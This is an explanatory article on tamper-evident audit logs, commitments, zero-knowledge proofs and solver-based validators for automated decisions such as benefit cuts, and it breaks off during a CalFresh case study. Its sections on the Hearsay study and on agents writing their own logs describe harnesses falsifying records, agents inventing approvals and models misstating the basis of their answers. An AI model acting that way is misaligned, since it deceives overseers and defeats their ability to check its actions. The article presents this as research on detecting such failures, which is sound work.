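# Zero-knowledge proofs and audit logs for automated decisions, and what they cannot do once a decision has taken effect

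## What has to be documented, and an example to follow

In an automated decision, software makes a choice that changes someone's position or the state of a system. Public agencies use such software to decide who receives welfare payments, whose taxes to audit and who gets a visa. Companies use it to approve loans, block accounts and delete files. The decision takes effect in a separate step, execution, when the payment goes out, the benefit stops or the system deletes the file. Afterwards, the person affected, an auditor or a court may ask what the software did, and the organisation needs evidence to answer.

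Three tools supply this documentation. An audit log is a record, in order, of what a system received, decided and did. Engineers can make it tamper-evident by tying each entry to the one before, so that later changes show. A symbolic validator is a program that checks a decision against rules written in formal logic or code. A zk-SNARK is a short, quickly checked proof that a computation ran as claimed, called "zero-knowledge" because the person checking it learns nothing else. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), a design for controlling software agents, includes tools of all three kinds. It has a policy check that anyone can repeat from the recorded inputs, a tamper-evident log of every decision, and, where the check depends on a calculation such as a drug dosage, either a zero-knowledge argument or a signed statement from trusted hardware.

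### An invented household

In this invented example, a household has two incomes, 1,000 and 600 a month, and receives a benefit of 300 a month. The income limit for the benefit is 2,000, so the household qualifies with 1,600. One month the agency's system imports the pay record of 1,000 twice, calculates an income of 2,600, and stops the benefit. Four months pass before anyone finds the error. By then the household has missed 1,200 in benefits and lost its home.

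Suppose the agency had all three tools. Its log would hold the three imported records, the total and the order to stop payment, all unaltered. Its validator would confirm that 2,600 is more than 2,000, and a proof would confirm the addition. The household would still be without a home, even though all of this evidence was genuine.

### Four questions about one decision

An inquiry into the stopped benefit has to treat four questions separately: what the system did, whether it followed its rules, whether the decision was right, and whether anyone can still change it. It is easy to mistake a solid answer to one for an answer to the next.

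The log should document what the system did, but even here it proves less than it seems to. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) works through the case of a software agent that sends emails under a policy requiring an approved grant for each external message. For one email, a log entry records a confirmation under the user's account. That entry shows only that the interface logged a confirmation, not that the email was authorised. For another email, no surviving record contains a grant, but the operator lost the server's log for the relevant hour in a storage migration. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because a grant may have existed and its record been lost.

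To find out whether the system followed its rules, an auditor needs both the rule and the record. *Faramesh* (2026), another control system for software agents, therefore logs decisions separately from effects. An execution log can confirm that something happened, but only the decision record can establish whether the system authorised it and under which policy. *Auditable Agents* (2026) allows three results when an auditor tests a rule against a record: compliance, violation, or "undecidable" if the record omits a field that the rule needs. The decision in the household's case is compliant if the only rule is that income above 2,000 ends the benefit, but it is a violation if the rules also require each month's pay to be counted once.

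Whether the decision was right depends on facts outside the system. The household earned 1,600, and checking the calculation cannot reveal that. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes tracing the inputs that lead to a decision and the effects that follow from it. Such a trace would lead from the 2,600 back to the faulty import and, if the records extended that far, forward to the unpaid rent. Someone who knows what the household earns would still have to notice that the number is wrong. A decision based on true facts can also be unfair. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a hardware-signed audit trail that supports transparency and challenges to decisions, but it acknowledges that non-discrimination depends on the training data and the scoring rubric, and that good human oversight depends on competent reviewers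 with the right incentives.

Contesting a decision means having someone with the power to change it examine it again. If that person agrees with the household, the agency can reverse the decision, restoring the state before execution, or compensate the household for an effect it cannot exactly undo. The agency can pay the missing 1,200 the same day, but the payment does not give the household back its home, where someone else may be living by then.

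### Hash, commitment and signature

The technical tools share a few building blocks, including the hash, a short fingerprint of data. The US standards agency NIST expects an approved hash function to produce output of a fixed length, and to make it infeasible to find an input that produces a given output or two different inputs that produce the same one. If someone changes the amount in the pay record from 1,000 to 1,001, the record's hash changes too. A particular hash function can stop providing this protection. According to IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function*, SHA-1 fell out of favour for most security purposes after practical attacks in 2017 produced different inputs with the same hash.

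A plain hash hides little when the data are easy to guess. Anyone who holds the hash of a monthly income can compute the hash of every whole amount up to 10,000 and see which one matches. A commitment avoids this by publishing a value that binds its maker to some data without revealing them. A common way to build one is to mix a long random value *r* into the data *m* before hashing, which gives the published value *c* = H(*r*, *m*). To open the commitment, the maker hands over *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *c*. If the agency publishes a commitment to its limit of 2,000 in January, it cannot convince a court in June that the limit was 1,500.

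A digital signature shows that a particular key signed a particular document. The signer computes it with a secret key, usually from the document's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the employer signs the pay record of 1,000, the agency can check that the record came from the employer unaltered. Both copies of the household's pay record would pass that check.

### Where the idea came from

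The proposal to use commitments and zero-knowledge proofs for automated decisions in law and public policy goes back to *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by seven authors from computer science, law and policy. The article considers cases like the household's and cites earlier work by the legal scholar Danielle Citron on systemic errors in automated eligibility decisions for US federal benefits. It argues against the view, dominant in the legal literature at the time, that transparency would solve the problem.

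The article's objections to disclosure are mostly practical. A tax authority that publishes its audit criteria shows evaders what to avoid, and a lender cannot publish its applicants' finances. Source code is hard to read even for experts, and with machine learning it shows the learning method but not the rule the system learned. A more basic problem is that a person who has read the rule still does not know whether the agency used it in her case. The article raises the same doubt about audit logs, because an outsider without the source code, the inputs and the full operating environment has no guarantee that a disclosed log reflects what the system did. If the program uses randomness, an operator can run it repeatedly and keep the result it prefers.

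In place of full disclosure Kroll and colleagues aimed at what they call procedural regularity: the decision-maker announces a set of rules and applies them consistently in each case. They break this down into four assurances:

- The same policy produced every decision.
- The decision-maker fixed and recorded the policy before knowing whom it would affect.
- Anyone with the policy and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
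- No interested party controls any random input.

The agency publishes a commitment A to its policy well before it decides any cases, for instance in an official gazette. For each case, it adds a commitment B to the facts and a commitment C to the outcome, together with a zero-knowledge proof that applying the policy in A to the facts in B gives the outcome in C. The public can check the proof and confirm that A is the same from case to case without seeing the policy or the facts. If someone challenges the outcome, a court can order the agency to open the commitments and compare their contents.

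The proof shows at the outset that the agency holds real contents for its commitment, which the commitment alone cannot show. Without the proof, an agency could publish a meaningless value that it is unable to open, and outsiders would learn of this only when a court asked the agency to open it. Even with the proof, the agency could still destroy the contents later. If it refuses to open a commitment, the article suggests that the overseer punish it and assume the worst about what is missing.

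The article's worked example is the US diversity visa lottery, which offers 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. The first results announced for the 2012 lottery were wrong because of programming errors and lax management. The software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw, and publishing the entries would have exposed the applicants. Kroll and colleagues propose that the State Department commit to its code and all applications, draw the random starting value from sources it does not control alone, and prove that the announced winners follow from these. They acknowledge a harder problem in a footnote: the operator might add entries for nonexistent applicants and give any winning places among them to whomever it likes. They call it "technically nontrivial" to prove that no such entries exist.

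The household's case shows the same difficulty more plainly. All four assurances hold, since the agency applied one rule to everybody, fixed it in advance, would get 2,600 again on every rerun, and left nothing to chance. At one point the article says audit logs let the public confirm that the decision-maker applied its policy to the "correct input". This overstates what the proof can establish, because it covers only the input inside the commitment, and here that input contains the same month's pay twice.

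The article states that procedural regularity does not guarantee a good policy. Verifying that software matches its specification does not show that the specification is correct, lawful or socially acceptable. The methods can be inefficient for some applications, so policymakers have to weigh that drawback, and they cannot fix a badly designed system afterwards. The proofs are also not meant to replace review by courts and other overseers. Legislators often leave laws vague on purpose, and the details get settled in disputes over particular cases, so the article advises programmers to build systems that others can review, not just systems that comply with a specification. The scheme would have helped the household in such a review, because a reviewer who opened commitment B would have seen the duplicate. But somebody had to ask for that review, and somebody had to have the power to order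 it, before the rent went unpaid for too long.

Later work applied the approach in areas with stronger reasons for secrecy. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies it to court-ordered surveillance, where judges, police and companies publish commitments to their actions and prove in zero knowledge that they behaved consistently. In *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights*, Bitan, Canetti and colleagues (2022) built a proof of concept for proving claims about investigative software in criminal cases without revealing the software. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* extends the approach to rules that are themselves secret, with a record-keeping scheme that also prevents back-dating.

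That last step makes it hard to dismiss an objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*. The paper calls technical methods of accountability essential but denies that they can replace transparency law, because they do not extend the participatory democratic values behind the US Freedom of Information Act. The objection is weaker where the income limit is public, as in the household's case, since people can read the rule and argue about it. Where the limit is secret, a household may be able to verify that the agency applied it to everyone alike but have no way to argue that 2,000 is too low.

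### The order of work

The log comes first because the later checks depend on what it contains. The agency can then check the decision against written rules. It can add a proof where the data have to stay secret, or where outsiders have no reason to trust the agency's own rerun. Someone then has to weigh all of this evidence, including its gaps, and the household needs the evidence in a form it can use to contest the decision.

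None of these steps stops a payment or keeps one going. *Auditable Agents* distinguishes between blocking an action at run time, which prevents harm, and checking the record, which makes it possible to hold someone to account afterwards. The first task is therefore to decide which effects may become final and on what conditions. For the benefits agency, this means deciding, before the system handles its first case, whether a computed income of 2,600 may stop a payment at once or only after the household has had time to object.

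## Keeping an audit log that reveals tampering

An ordinary log gives little protection against the people who run it. If the benefits agency keeps its records in a database table, an administrator can change the second pay record of 1,000 to a more plausible figure, and the table will look normal. A tamper-evident log lets anyone who kept a small piece of data from before the change detect that the log was altered. To build one, the agency decides what each entry records, signs the entry, links it to the previous entry with a hash, and gives the latest hash to outsiders. Someone must then check the log against the hashes the outsiders hold.

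### Choosing the fields

An auditor can test a rule only against fields the log records. For an automated decision, the log needs the input and its source, the versions of the model and the rules, the output, the action taken, the authority for that action, and the time. The source matters most in the household's case. Two entries of "income 1,000" could come from two jobs, but if both have the same employer, pay period and reference number, a reader can see they describe one payment. The rule version matters if the agency raises the limit in April and later has to show which limit it applied in March.

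*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) divides each entry of a log for software agents into eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks and their results, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent had used, the versions of the code, and any delegation from another agent. Recording the proposal and the command separately lets investigators see whether the action changed between them. The fields also make the log easier to search. In a synthetic incident, a field lookup found the one relevant policy check, while a text search of a plain log returned 79 matches. The researchers planted the incident and wrote the queries, so investigators of a real failure may gain less.

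A log entry can still omit an important detail. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that a current draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the requested action but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. An agency that recorded only these fields could log "stop payment" without the amount.

The software also has to write every entry in exactly one way, byte for byte. "1000" and "1000.0" mean the same income but have different hashes, and so do two copies of a record with their fields in different orders. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a binary format that fixes the field order and the encoding of numbers.

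### Chaining the entries

The component that creates an entry signs it. The software then computes a chain value from the previous chain value and the hash of the new entry:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, H(*e*ᵢ))

The household's entries for the month would look like this. The chain values are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous chain value | New chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
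| 1 | Pay record, employer A, 1,000 | 0000 | 4f1a |
| 2 | Pay record, employer B, 600 | 4f1a | 9c27 |
| 3 | Pay record, employer A, 1,000 | 9c27 | b803 |
| 4 | Total 2,600; limit 2,000; not eligible | b803 | 61de |
| 5 | Order to stop payment of 300 | 61de | e95b |

Suppose an official wants the duplicate to look like a third job and changes "employer A" to "employer C" in entry 3. The chain value for that entry is now 2d70, but entry 4 still contains b803, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds the break. If the official has access to the agency's key, they can repair the break by recomputing entries 3, 4 and 5 and signing them again. The rewritten log passes every internal check, but it now ends in 07ac, and anyone outside the agency who kept the original final value, e95b, can see that the log has changed.

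The technique comes from work on dating documents. Digital files are easy to modify, which makes it hard to certify when someone created or last changed one. *How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed procedures that make it infeasible to back-date or forward-date a document, even if the time-stamping service colludes with the user. In one procedure, the service links the hashes of all submitted documents into a single list, so that nobody can later insert another document between them. The service handles only hashes, so the documents stay private.

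### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

As a plain chain grows, proving that it contains a particular entry takes more data. Suppose the agency's log has 1,000,000 entries and a court holds only the latest chain value. To prove that the order against the household is in the log, the agency has to supply the hash of every later entry so that the court can recompute the chain to its end. If the order is in the middle of the log, the agency has to supply 500,000 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 16 megabytes.

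A Merkle tree shortens the proof. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value, the root, remains. In a log of eight entries, the agency can prove that entry 3 belongs by supplying three hashes: that of entry 4, that of the pair 1–2, and that of the group 5–8. The court hashes entry 3, combines the result with the three hashes in turn, and compares the outcome with the root it already holds. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of 1,000,000 entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

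Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) reports a similar gap. With 80 million events, a chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event is in the log, while the tree needed 3 kilobytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware computed the signatures.

The same paper addresses a problem that membership proofs do not solve. An agency could prove in January that entry 3 is in its log, replace the entry in February, and prove in March that the new version is in the log. To catch this, an auditor demands an incremental proof, which shows that a later root contains everything an earlier root contained. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had three entries and now receives the root for seven. The agency supplies five hashes: those of the pair 1–2, entry 3, entry 4, the pair 5–6,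 and entry 7. The auditor recomputes the old root from the first two hashes, treating the rest of the tree as empty, and the new root from all five. If both match, the auditor has confirmed that entries 1 to 3 have not changed without reading any of them.

Web browsers rely on this method through Certificate Transparency, a scheme in which public logs record the certificates that authenticate websites, and anyone can ask for both kinds of proof. *Right to History* (2026) applies the scheme to the actions of AI agents. When somebody submits a certificate, the log operator returns a signed promise to include it within a set time. If a benefits agency printed such a promise in every decision letter, the household could later prove that an entry should exist, even if the agency had left it out.

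### Giving the latest hash to outsiders

The outsider can be an auditor, a court, a time-stamping service, an official gazette or a public blockchain. It receives a 32-byte value that reveals nothing about the household. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish theirs on a blockchain, which they consider worthwhile when two organisations in dispute have not agreed on a neutral party beforehand. For internal audits, they consider a chain on write-once storage sufficient. A benefits agency already answers to courts and public auditors, so it has little need for a blockchain.

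The more often the agency publishes, the less of the log it could still rewrite. If it logs one entry a second and publishes after every 100 entries, at most the last 100 seconds of entries are unprotected. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing 100,000 entries at this rate costs $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computing charge in 100 test transactions but assumed the prices.

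An outside copy of the hash exposes several kinds of tampering that the log alone would hide.

A hash chain alone cannot reveal that entries have been deleted from the end of a log. If someone deletes entries 4 and 5 from a five-entry log, entries 1 to 3 still form a valid chain. The check in *PerceptFence* (2026), a privacy filter for assistants that watch a user's screen, accepts a shortened log and even an empty one, as its documentation acknowledges. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone caught nine out of ten and missed the one at the end, where no later entry could reveal the break. Publishing the latest hash protects the entries up to that point, but not those added afterwards. An operator can leave more entries unprotected by publishing late, so someone has to watch for missing publications.

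**Different versions for different readers.** The agency could show the court one log and the household another, each internally consistent. In the same tests, neither the chain nor the tree detected any of the ten such splits, but comparison with published roots detected them all. Publication works because everybody sees the same value. Without it, auditors have to share the values they receive and demand incremental proofs between those values. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is honest and that people who submit events forward the log's reply immediately. They also warn that an operator who knows nobody will check an entry can change it undetected.

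A thief with the signing key can produce entries that look genuine. The thief cannot change entries whose hash outsiders already hold, but nothing in the log distinguishes true entries from false ones written after the theft. The agency has to use other evidence to establish when the theft happened, and distrust every entry signed since then.

The chain proves the sequence of the entries, but their times come from the agency's own computers, which can be wrong. If an outside service stamps the latest hash at noon every day, an entry that first appears under Tuesday's stamp existed by Tuesday noon and came after everything under Monday's. An official therefore cannot make the order to stop payment look a month older than it is. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against signed mandates, uses ordinary timestamps at first, with stamps from a qualified provider planned for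 later. EU law presumes that qualified stamps are accurate.

### What no check of the log can find

A hash protects an entry only from the moment somebody writes it, so it can't protect against events that nobody logged or entries that were false from the start. If the import program had warned of a duplicate and a clerk had dismissed the warning, but no component had logged either step, every signature and hash in the household's log would still be valid.

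*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that this limit is general. Suppose two months have identical logs, but in one the agency followed its rules throughout, while in the other a clerk also stopped a payment by a route that the log does not cover. Someone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both months, and so cannot certify that the agency followed its rules in either. Signatures, chains and published hashes do not help, because the missing event alters none of them. *Mandato* therefore promises too much when it states that an auditor can verify the completeness of its log without trusting the operator. The auditor can verify that no recorded entry has disappeared. A violation is easier to prove, because one authentic example is enough. If the rules require the agency to count each month's pay once, entries 1, 3 and 4 show that it broke them, whatever else is missing.

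In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of hash chains on AI agents that write software. Such an agent is run by a program called a harness, which passes messages between the language model and its tools and also writes the record. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. Omissions also occurred without interference. One widely used harness rejected replies that contained several tool calls and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, which left gaps in its records in 19 of 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

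Careful reading is a poor substitute for a log that reveals tampering. In one test, researchers altered one passage in each of 115 records. Of three language models, the one best at telling altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another model caught 85% of the altered copies but also flagged 42% of the originals. Three people read each copy and decided by majority vote, which caught 37% of the altered copies.

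The remedy is a second record kept by someone else. Dai and colleagues placed a logging program outside the harness, where it recorded all traffic with the model, every process started and every file changed. They then compared the two records. Anything only in the outside record was an omission, and anything only in the harness's record was an invention or a change. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. In 84 unaltered records, it reported no invented passages, and the omissions it reported were rejected replies that the harness's record had in fact left out. The test covered short programming tasks under a single operator who was assumed to be honest. An attacker who knew the rules also evaded the comparison by repeating genuine sentences from elsewhere in the record, and the researchers had to tighten the rules to prevent this.

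This comparison could have caught the household's error. Suppose the payroll service keeps its own list of the records it sends. If that list shows one record of 1,000 for the month and the agency's log shows two imports, entry 3 has no match in the list. If the payroll service sent the record twice, the two lists agree and the comparison misses the error. The household's bank statements are another independent record, and they show whether the benefit arrived.

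An agent that can write to its own log raises all these problems, because it can omit its actions, invent an approval and sign both versions of the log. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the harness had no access to the outside record and could reach the model only through the logging program. An organisation can similarly route payments through a gateway that keeps its own log and is outside the agent's control. Hardware can also sign a statement of which software ran on the gateway, which makes it harder to bypass the logging unnoticed. The gateway still cannot log actions that do not pass through it.

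### Logging a model's reasons

Many systems now use language models that write reasons along with their answers. Suppose a model handling the household's case had written, "I checked all pay records, and the income exceeds the limit." A signed log entry with this sentence proves that the logging component recorded it at that point. A second, independent record can also prove that the model produced it. Neither record proves that the model checked anything or that the stated reason determined the result.

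Dai and colleagues measured how reliably models report the basis of their own answers. They asked three models to read the record of an agent's run, name the fault, quote the passages they relied on, and label which of those passages had support beyond the agent's own words. A mechanical rule then checked who had written each passage. The models named the fault correctly in 74 to 91% of runs, but overstated the share of supported passages by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. Between 4 and 15% of their quotations did not appear in the material. Because the experiment only compares the models' claims with their quotations, it does not show what inside a model led to its answer. Even a reason whose quotations all check out could be a justification added afterwards.

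In another experiment, the researchers changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result. The outside record of the model's traffic logged the false result as the model received it. Only the separate record of processes revealed the change, because it held the failed test's exit code.

Designers disagree about whether to log reasons. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave them out because they vary between models and versions, can expose private data or trade secrets, and may fall under a provider's contractual ban on logging. Rowstron (2026) keeps them in *Agentic Witnessing*, a design in which an AI auditor examines a company's private files inside secure hardware, and both the auditor and the company sign a running hash of their exchange. The company also receives an encrypted report of the auditor's reasoning. Rowstron describes this reasoning as what led to the verdict,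 but the signatures support only the narrower claim that the auditor wrote the text after receiving the files. Logged reasons can still give an investigator a lead. In the household's case, logged reasons that listed three jobs might have led somebody to ask where the third one came from.

### A decision record for hospitals

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision record for hospital tasks such as finding a patient a nursing-home place. A language model proposes an action, and a separate rule-based layer approves it, returns it for revision, blocks it or passes it to a person. The record lists the evidence, the policies that applied, the alternatives considered, the verdict, and who confirmed it. It also gives the source, time and degree of uncertainty of each piece of evidence, along with any conflicting evidence. Before the model proposes an action, the system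 hashes the patient information then available, so nobody can defend or criticise the decision with facts that arrived later.

A record like this would have suited the household's case. The first hash would reveal any later change to the three pay records the system read, and the field for conflicting evidence could hold two records with the same reference number. A program or person would still have to compare the reference numbers.

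Wu and colleagues tested the system on hospital data and synthetic patients, but not in live care. Adding an entry took less than 0.04 milliseconds, and checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 656 milliseconds. The control steps together took less than 1% of the time per case, and the language model took most of the rest. Processing time is therefore a weak argument against keeping such a log. The system also caught 91% of 1,000 faults planted in the synthetic cases and 87% of 500 in the hospital data, though the researchers had derived the types of fault from the rules the system enforces. No case reached approval, partly because required documents were missing from the data, so the tests produced no record of an action that went ahead, which is the kind a dispute would depend on.

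Like the other designs, this one depends on an outside witness. Wu and colleagues say that someone with enough access could cut the log short or replace both the log and the tool that checks it. They therefore require regular publication of the latest hash, write-once storage, and a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight body.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, here the agency. In the text adopted in 2024, both must keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least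 six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The household's error came to light after four months. If it had taken seven, an agency that kept its logs only for the minimum period could already have deleted the two identical pay records.

These duties do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The Act covers a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A program that only adds incomes and compares the total with a limit may not count as an AI system under the Act,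 in which case these duties would not help the household.

The Act also sets few requirements for the quality of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic protection, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* adds that it does not specify which records would settle a particular dispute or who should write them. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In September 2026, the international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

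### Keeping records and deleting them

A log of benefit decisions contains people's incomes, employers and family circumstances. The longer the agency keeps it, the more damage a leak can do. EU data protection law also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims, but removing an entry would break the chain.

The usual solution is to store the personal data encrypted outside the chain and put only a hash in the entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for AI agents, clears the encrypted data when the retention period ends and logs the deletion as a further entry. The chain still verifies, and each decision and its outcome remain provable. Crosby and Wallach instead use a tree that lets an operator remove old events under agreed rules and prove that it removed no others. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime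 Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an organisation that deletes old records must either keep the hashes needed to check the rest or accept a date before which nobody can check the log.

Erasure can fail in ways that are easy to miss. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the software derives each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, so deleting the entry's key does not erase the entry's data while the batch key exists. They do not claim that destroying keys satisfies data protection law. The remaining hash can also reveal the data, since a monthly income is easy to guess from its plain hash. The agency should therefore put a commitment in the entry instead of a plain hash, and destroy the commitment's random value together with the data.

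Early deletion also harms the people it is supposed to protect. If the agency erases the pay records before the household objects, the log will still prove that the agency calculated 2,600 and stopped the payment, but nobody will be able to see that the same 1,000 appears twice. The agency should keep the data at least until the deadline for objections has passed and any dispute has ended. The objection period should start when the household learns of the decision, because it cannot object before then.

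## Checking a decision against written rules with a symbolic validator

Once the log holds the inputs and the decision, a symbolic validator can test the decision against the agency's written rules. The same rules and facts always give the same result. The idea goes back at least to 1986, when Sergot and colleagues published the British Nationality Act as a logic program.

### From a written rule to a verdict

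Checking the household's case takes five steps:

1. A lawyer or programmer translates the rule into logic. "A household with an income above 2,000 is not eligible" becomes *income > 2,000 → not eligible*.
2. The software takes the facts from the log: pay records of 1,000, 600 and 1,000, with income defined as their sum.
3. It adds the proposed decision, *not eligible*.
4. A solver works out whether all these statements can be true together.
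5. The software logs the verdict with the facts and the version of the rule.

Since 2,600 is more than 2,000, the statements agree, and the validator accepts the decision to stop the benefit.

The validator's acceptance shows only that stopping the benefit is consistent with the rule. The rule covers incomes above 2,000 but doesn't cover lower ones, so the validator would also accept the stop with the correct income of 1,600. To find out whether the rule requires the stop, the agency also has to test the opposite decision, *eligible*. At 2,600, that decision contradicts the rule, so the benefit has to end. At 1,600, neither decision contradicts it, so the rule gives the agency no ground for stopping the payment.

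Neither test finds the duplicate. The agency needs a further rule that two pay records with the same employer, pay period and reference number cannot both count towards income. With that rule, the solver rejects the household's calculation whatever the decision. But somebody has to think of the rule beforehand and word it carefully, because a rule against two equal payments from one employer in a month would also flag people who are paid every two weeks.

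### How a solver reaches its answer

A satisfiability solver takes a formula built from statements that can each be true or false and looks for a combination of values that makes the formula true. It tries a value for one statement, works out what follows for the others, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. Each contradiction rules out many combinations, so the solver rarely has to try them all. If it finds a combination that works, it returns "satisfiable", and anyone can confirm this by putting the values into the formula. If it has ruled out every combination, it returns "unsatisfiable".

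Eligibility rules also contain amounts and dates. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends the method with rules for arithmetic and equality, so the solver can handle statements such as *income > 2,000*. Z3 is a widely used SMT solver.

An answer of "unsatisfiable" needs a different kind of evidence, because there is no working combination to show. The solver can supply a refutation, a proof that starts from the given statements and ends in a contradiction. This is the refutation for the household if the agency proposes to keep paying:

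| Step | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income = 1,000 + 600 + 1,000 | Logged pay records |
| 2 | Income is at most 2,000, or the household is not eligible | Income rule |
| 3 | The household is eligible | Decision under test |
| 4 | Income is more than 2,000 | Arithmetic on step 1 |
| 5 | The household is not eligible | Steps 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Contradiction | Steps 3 and 5 |

Step 5 uses resolution, the rule that if at least one of two statements is true and the first is false, the second must be true. A reader can check each step separately without having to trust the solver. Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the statements that conflict by themselves. In a rule book with hundreds of provisions, the core identifies the few involved in the conflict. With the rule against duplicates in place, the core would contain that rule and log entries 1 and 3.

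### Before or after execution

The validator can block a decision only if the agency runs it before sending the order to stop payment. A later check can only report the violation. But once somebody has written the rule against duplicates, the agency can check every logged decision against it and find other households affected by the same error.

Designers of software agents place the check at different points before execution. *PolicyGuard* (2026) puts a verifier between the agent and its tools. The verifier passes or blocks each call that would change something, while read-only calls skip the check. Because the verifier is a language model, its verdicts come without a proof. *Sapien* (2026) allows a call only if the calls so far, followed by the new one, form the beginning of a permitted sequence. A benefits agency could use this to require a notice to the household before any order to stop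 payment. *Soteria* (2026) checks the agent's whole plan in advance and rejects it if any possible run could break a policy, get stuck or call a tool with invalid arguments.

### Why the check covers the output and not the model

The solver receives the facts and the decision, but nothing about how a model reached it. If a model stopped the benefit because of the household's postcode, its decision would still pass the check as long as the logged income exceeded the limit.

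*A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that can prove properties of small neural networks, for instance that a collision-avoidance network orders a turn whenever another aircraft comes within a set radius. Such proofs become exponentially harder as a network gets deeper and wider, so they are not feasible for large language models. Designers therefore treat a language model's outputs as untrusted proposals and check them.

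The same limitation applies to reasons that a model writes down. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), a simulated trader sent a risk manager a few structured claims, such as "risk within limit", and a short text. The risk manager checked the claims against shared limits and used the text only as background. In the household's case, a validator can check the claim "income exceeds the limit" but not the sentence "I checked all pay records".

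Guo and colleagues sort designs that combine neural networks with symbolic rules by three abilities: verification (proving that a system follows a rule), traceability (reconstructing how it reached a decision) and correction (fixing an error without retraining the model). The ratings below are the reviewers' judgements, not measurements. The second column applies each design to the household.

| Design | In the household's case | Verification | Traceability | Correction |
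|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network reads, rules decide | A model reads the payslips, and a rule engine adds and compares | Low | High | High |
| Rules shape the training | Training penalises the model for approving incomes above 2,000 | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Logic program with learned parts | Each payslip reading gets a probability, which the program carries through its proof | Medium | High | Medium |
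| Solver decides, network guides | A model suggests which rules to try, and the solver derives the result | High | High | Low |
| Model uses a knowledge graph | A model looks up facts and rules in a database that staff can edit | Low | High | High |

The first design suits a benefits agency. Its verification rating is low because nobody can prove that the network reads every payslip correctly, but a caseworker who sees the same 1,000 listed twice can delete one entry and run the rules again. The fourth design has the highest verification rating. Guo and colleagues call its output "mathematically correct by definition", but that holds only for the rules and facts the solver received.

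The review reports some strong results for such combinations. One system for robots cut the execution of unsafe plans under attack from 92% to 2.5%, and another, AgentSpec, prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents. An agency should read these figures as the developers' claims about their own test cases, since they do not measure how well anyone would encode a benefits manual.

### The CalFresh study

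Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, applied a solver to the law governing CalFresh, California's version of the US food assistance programme SNAP. When a county approves, refuses, cuts or ends the benefit, it must send a notice explaining the legal basis. The study tests whether that explanation can justify a person's or a program's decision under the rules.

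The researchers divided the state's CalFresh manual into provisions and extracted the nouns and verbs that carry legal meaning. They turned these into a fixed vocabulary of terms such as *GrossIncome*, merging terms that a language model rated as near-identical. OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, then translated each provision into a logical rule for Z3, and the researchers stored each rule with its citation. The same model translated the explanations from the counties' notices into the same vocabulary. The original case files were not available, so the researchers took the explanations and facts from published appeal decisions.

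In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits in 2020 because his income was too high for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver returned "satisfiable", meaning the explanation fitted the rule. The researchers then changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation. This time the solver returned "unsatisfiable", with the provision on gross income in its unsatisfiable core.

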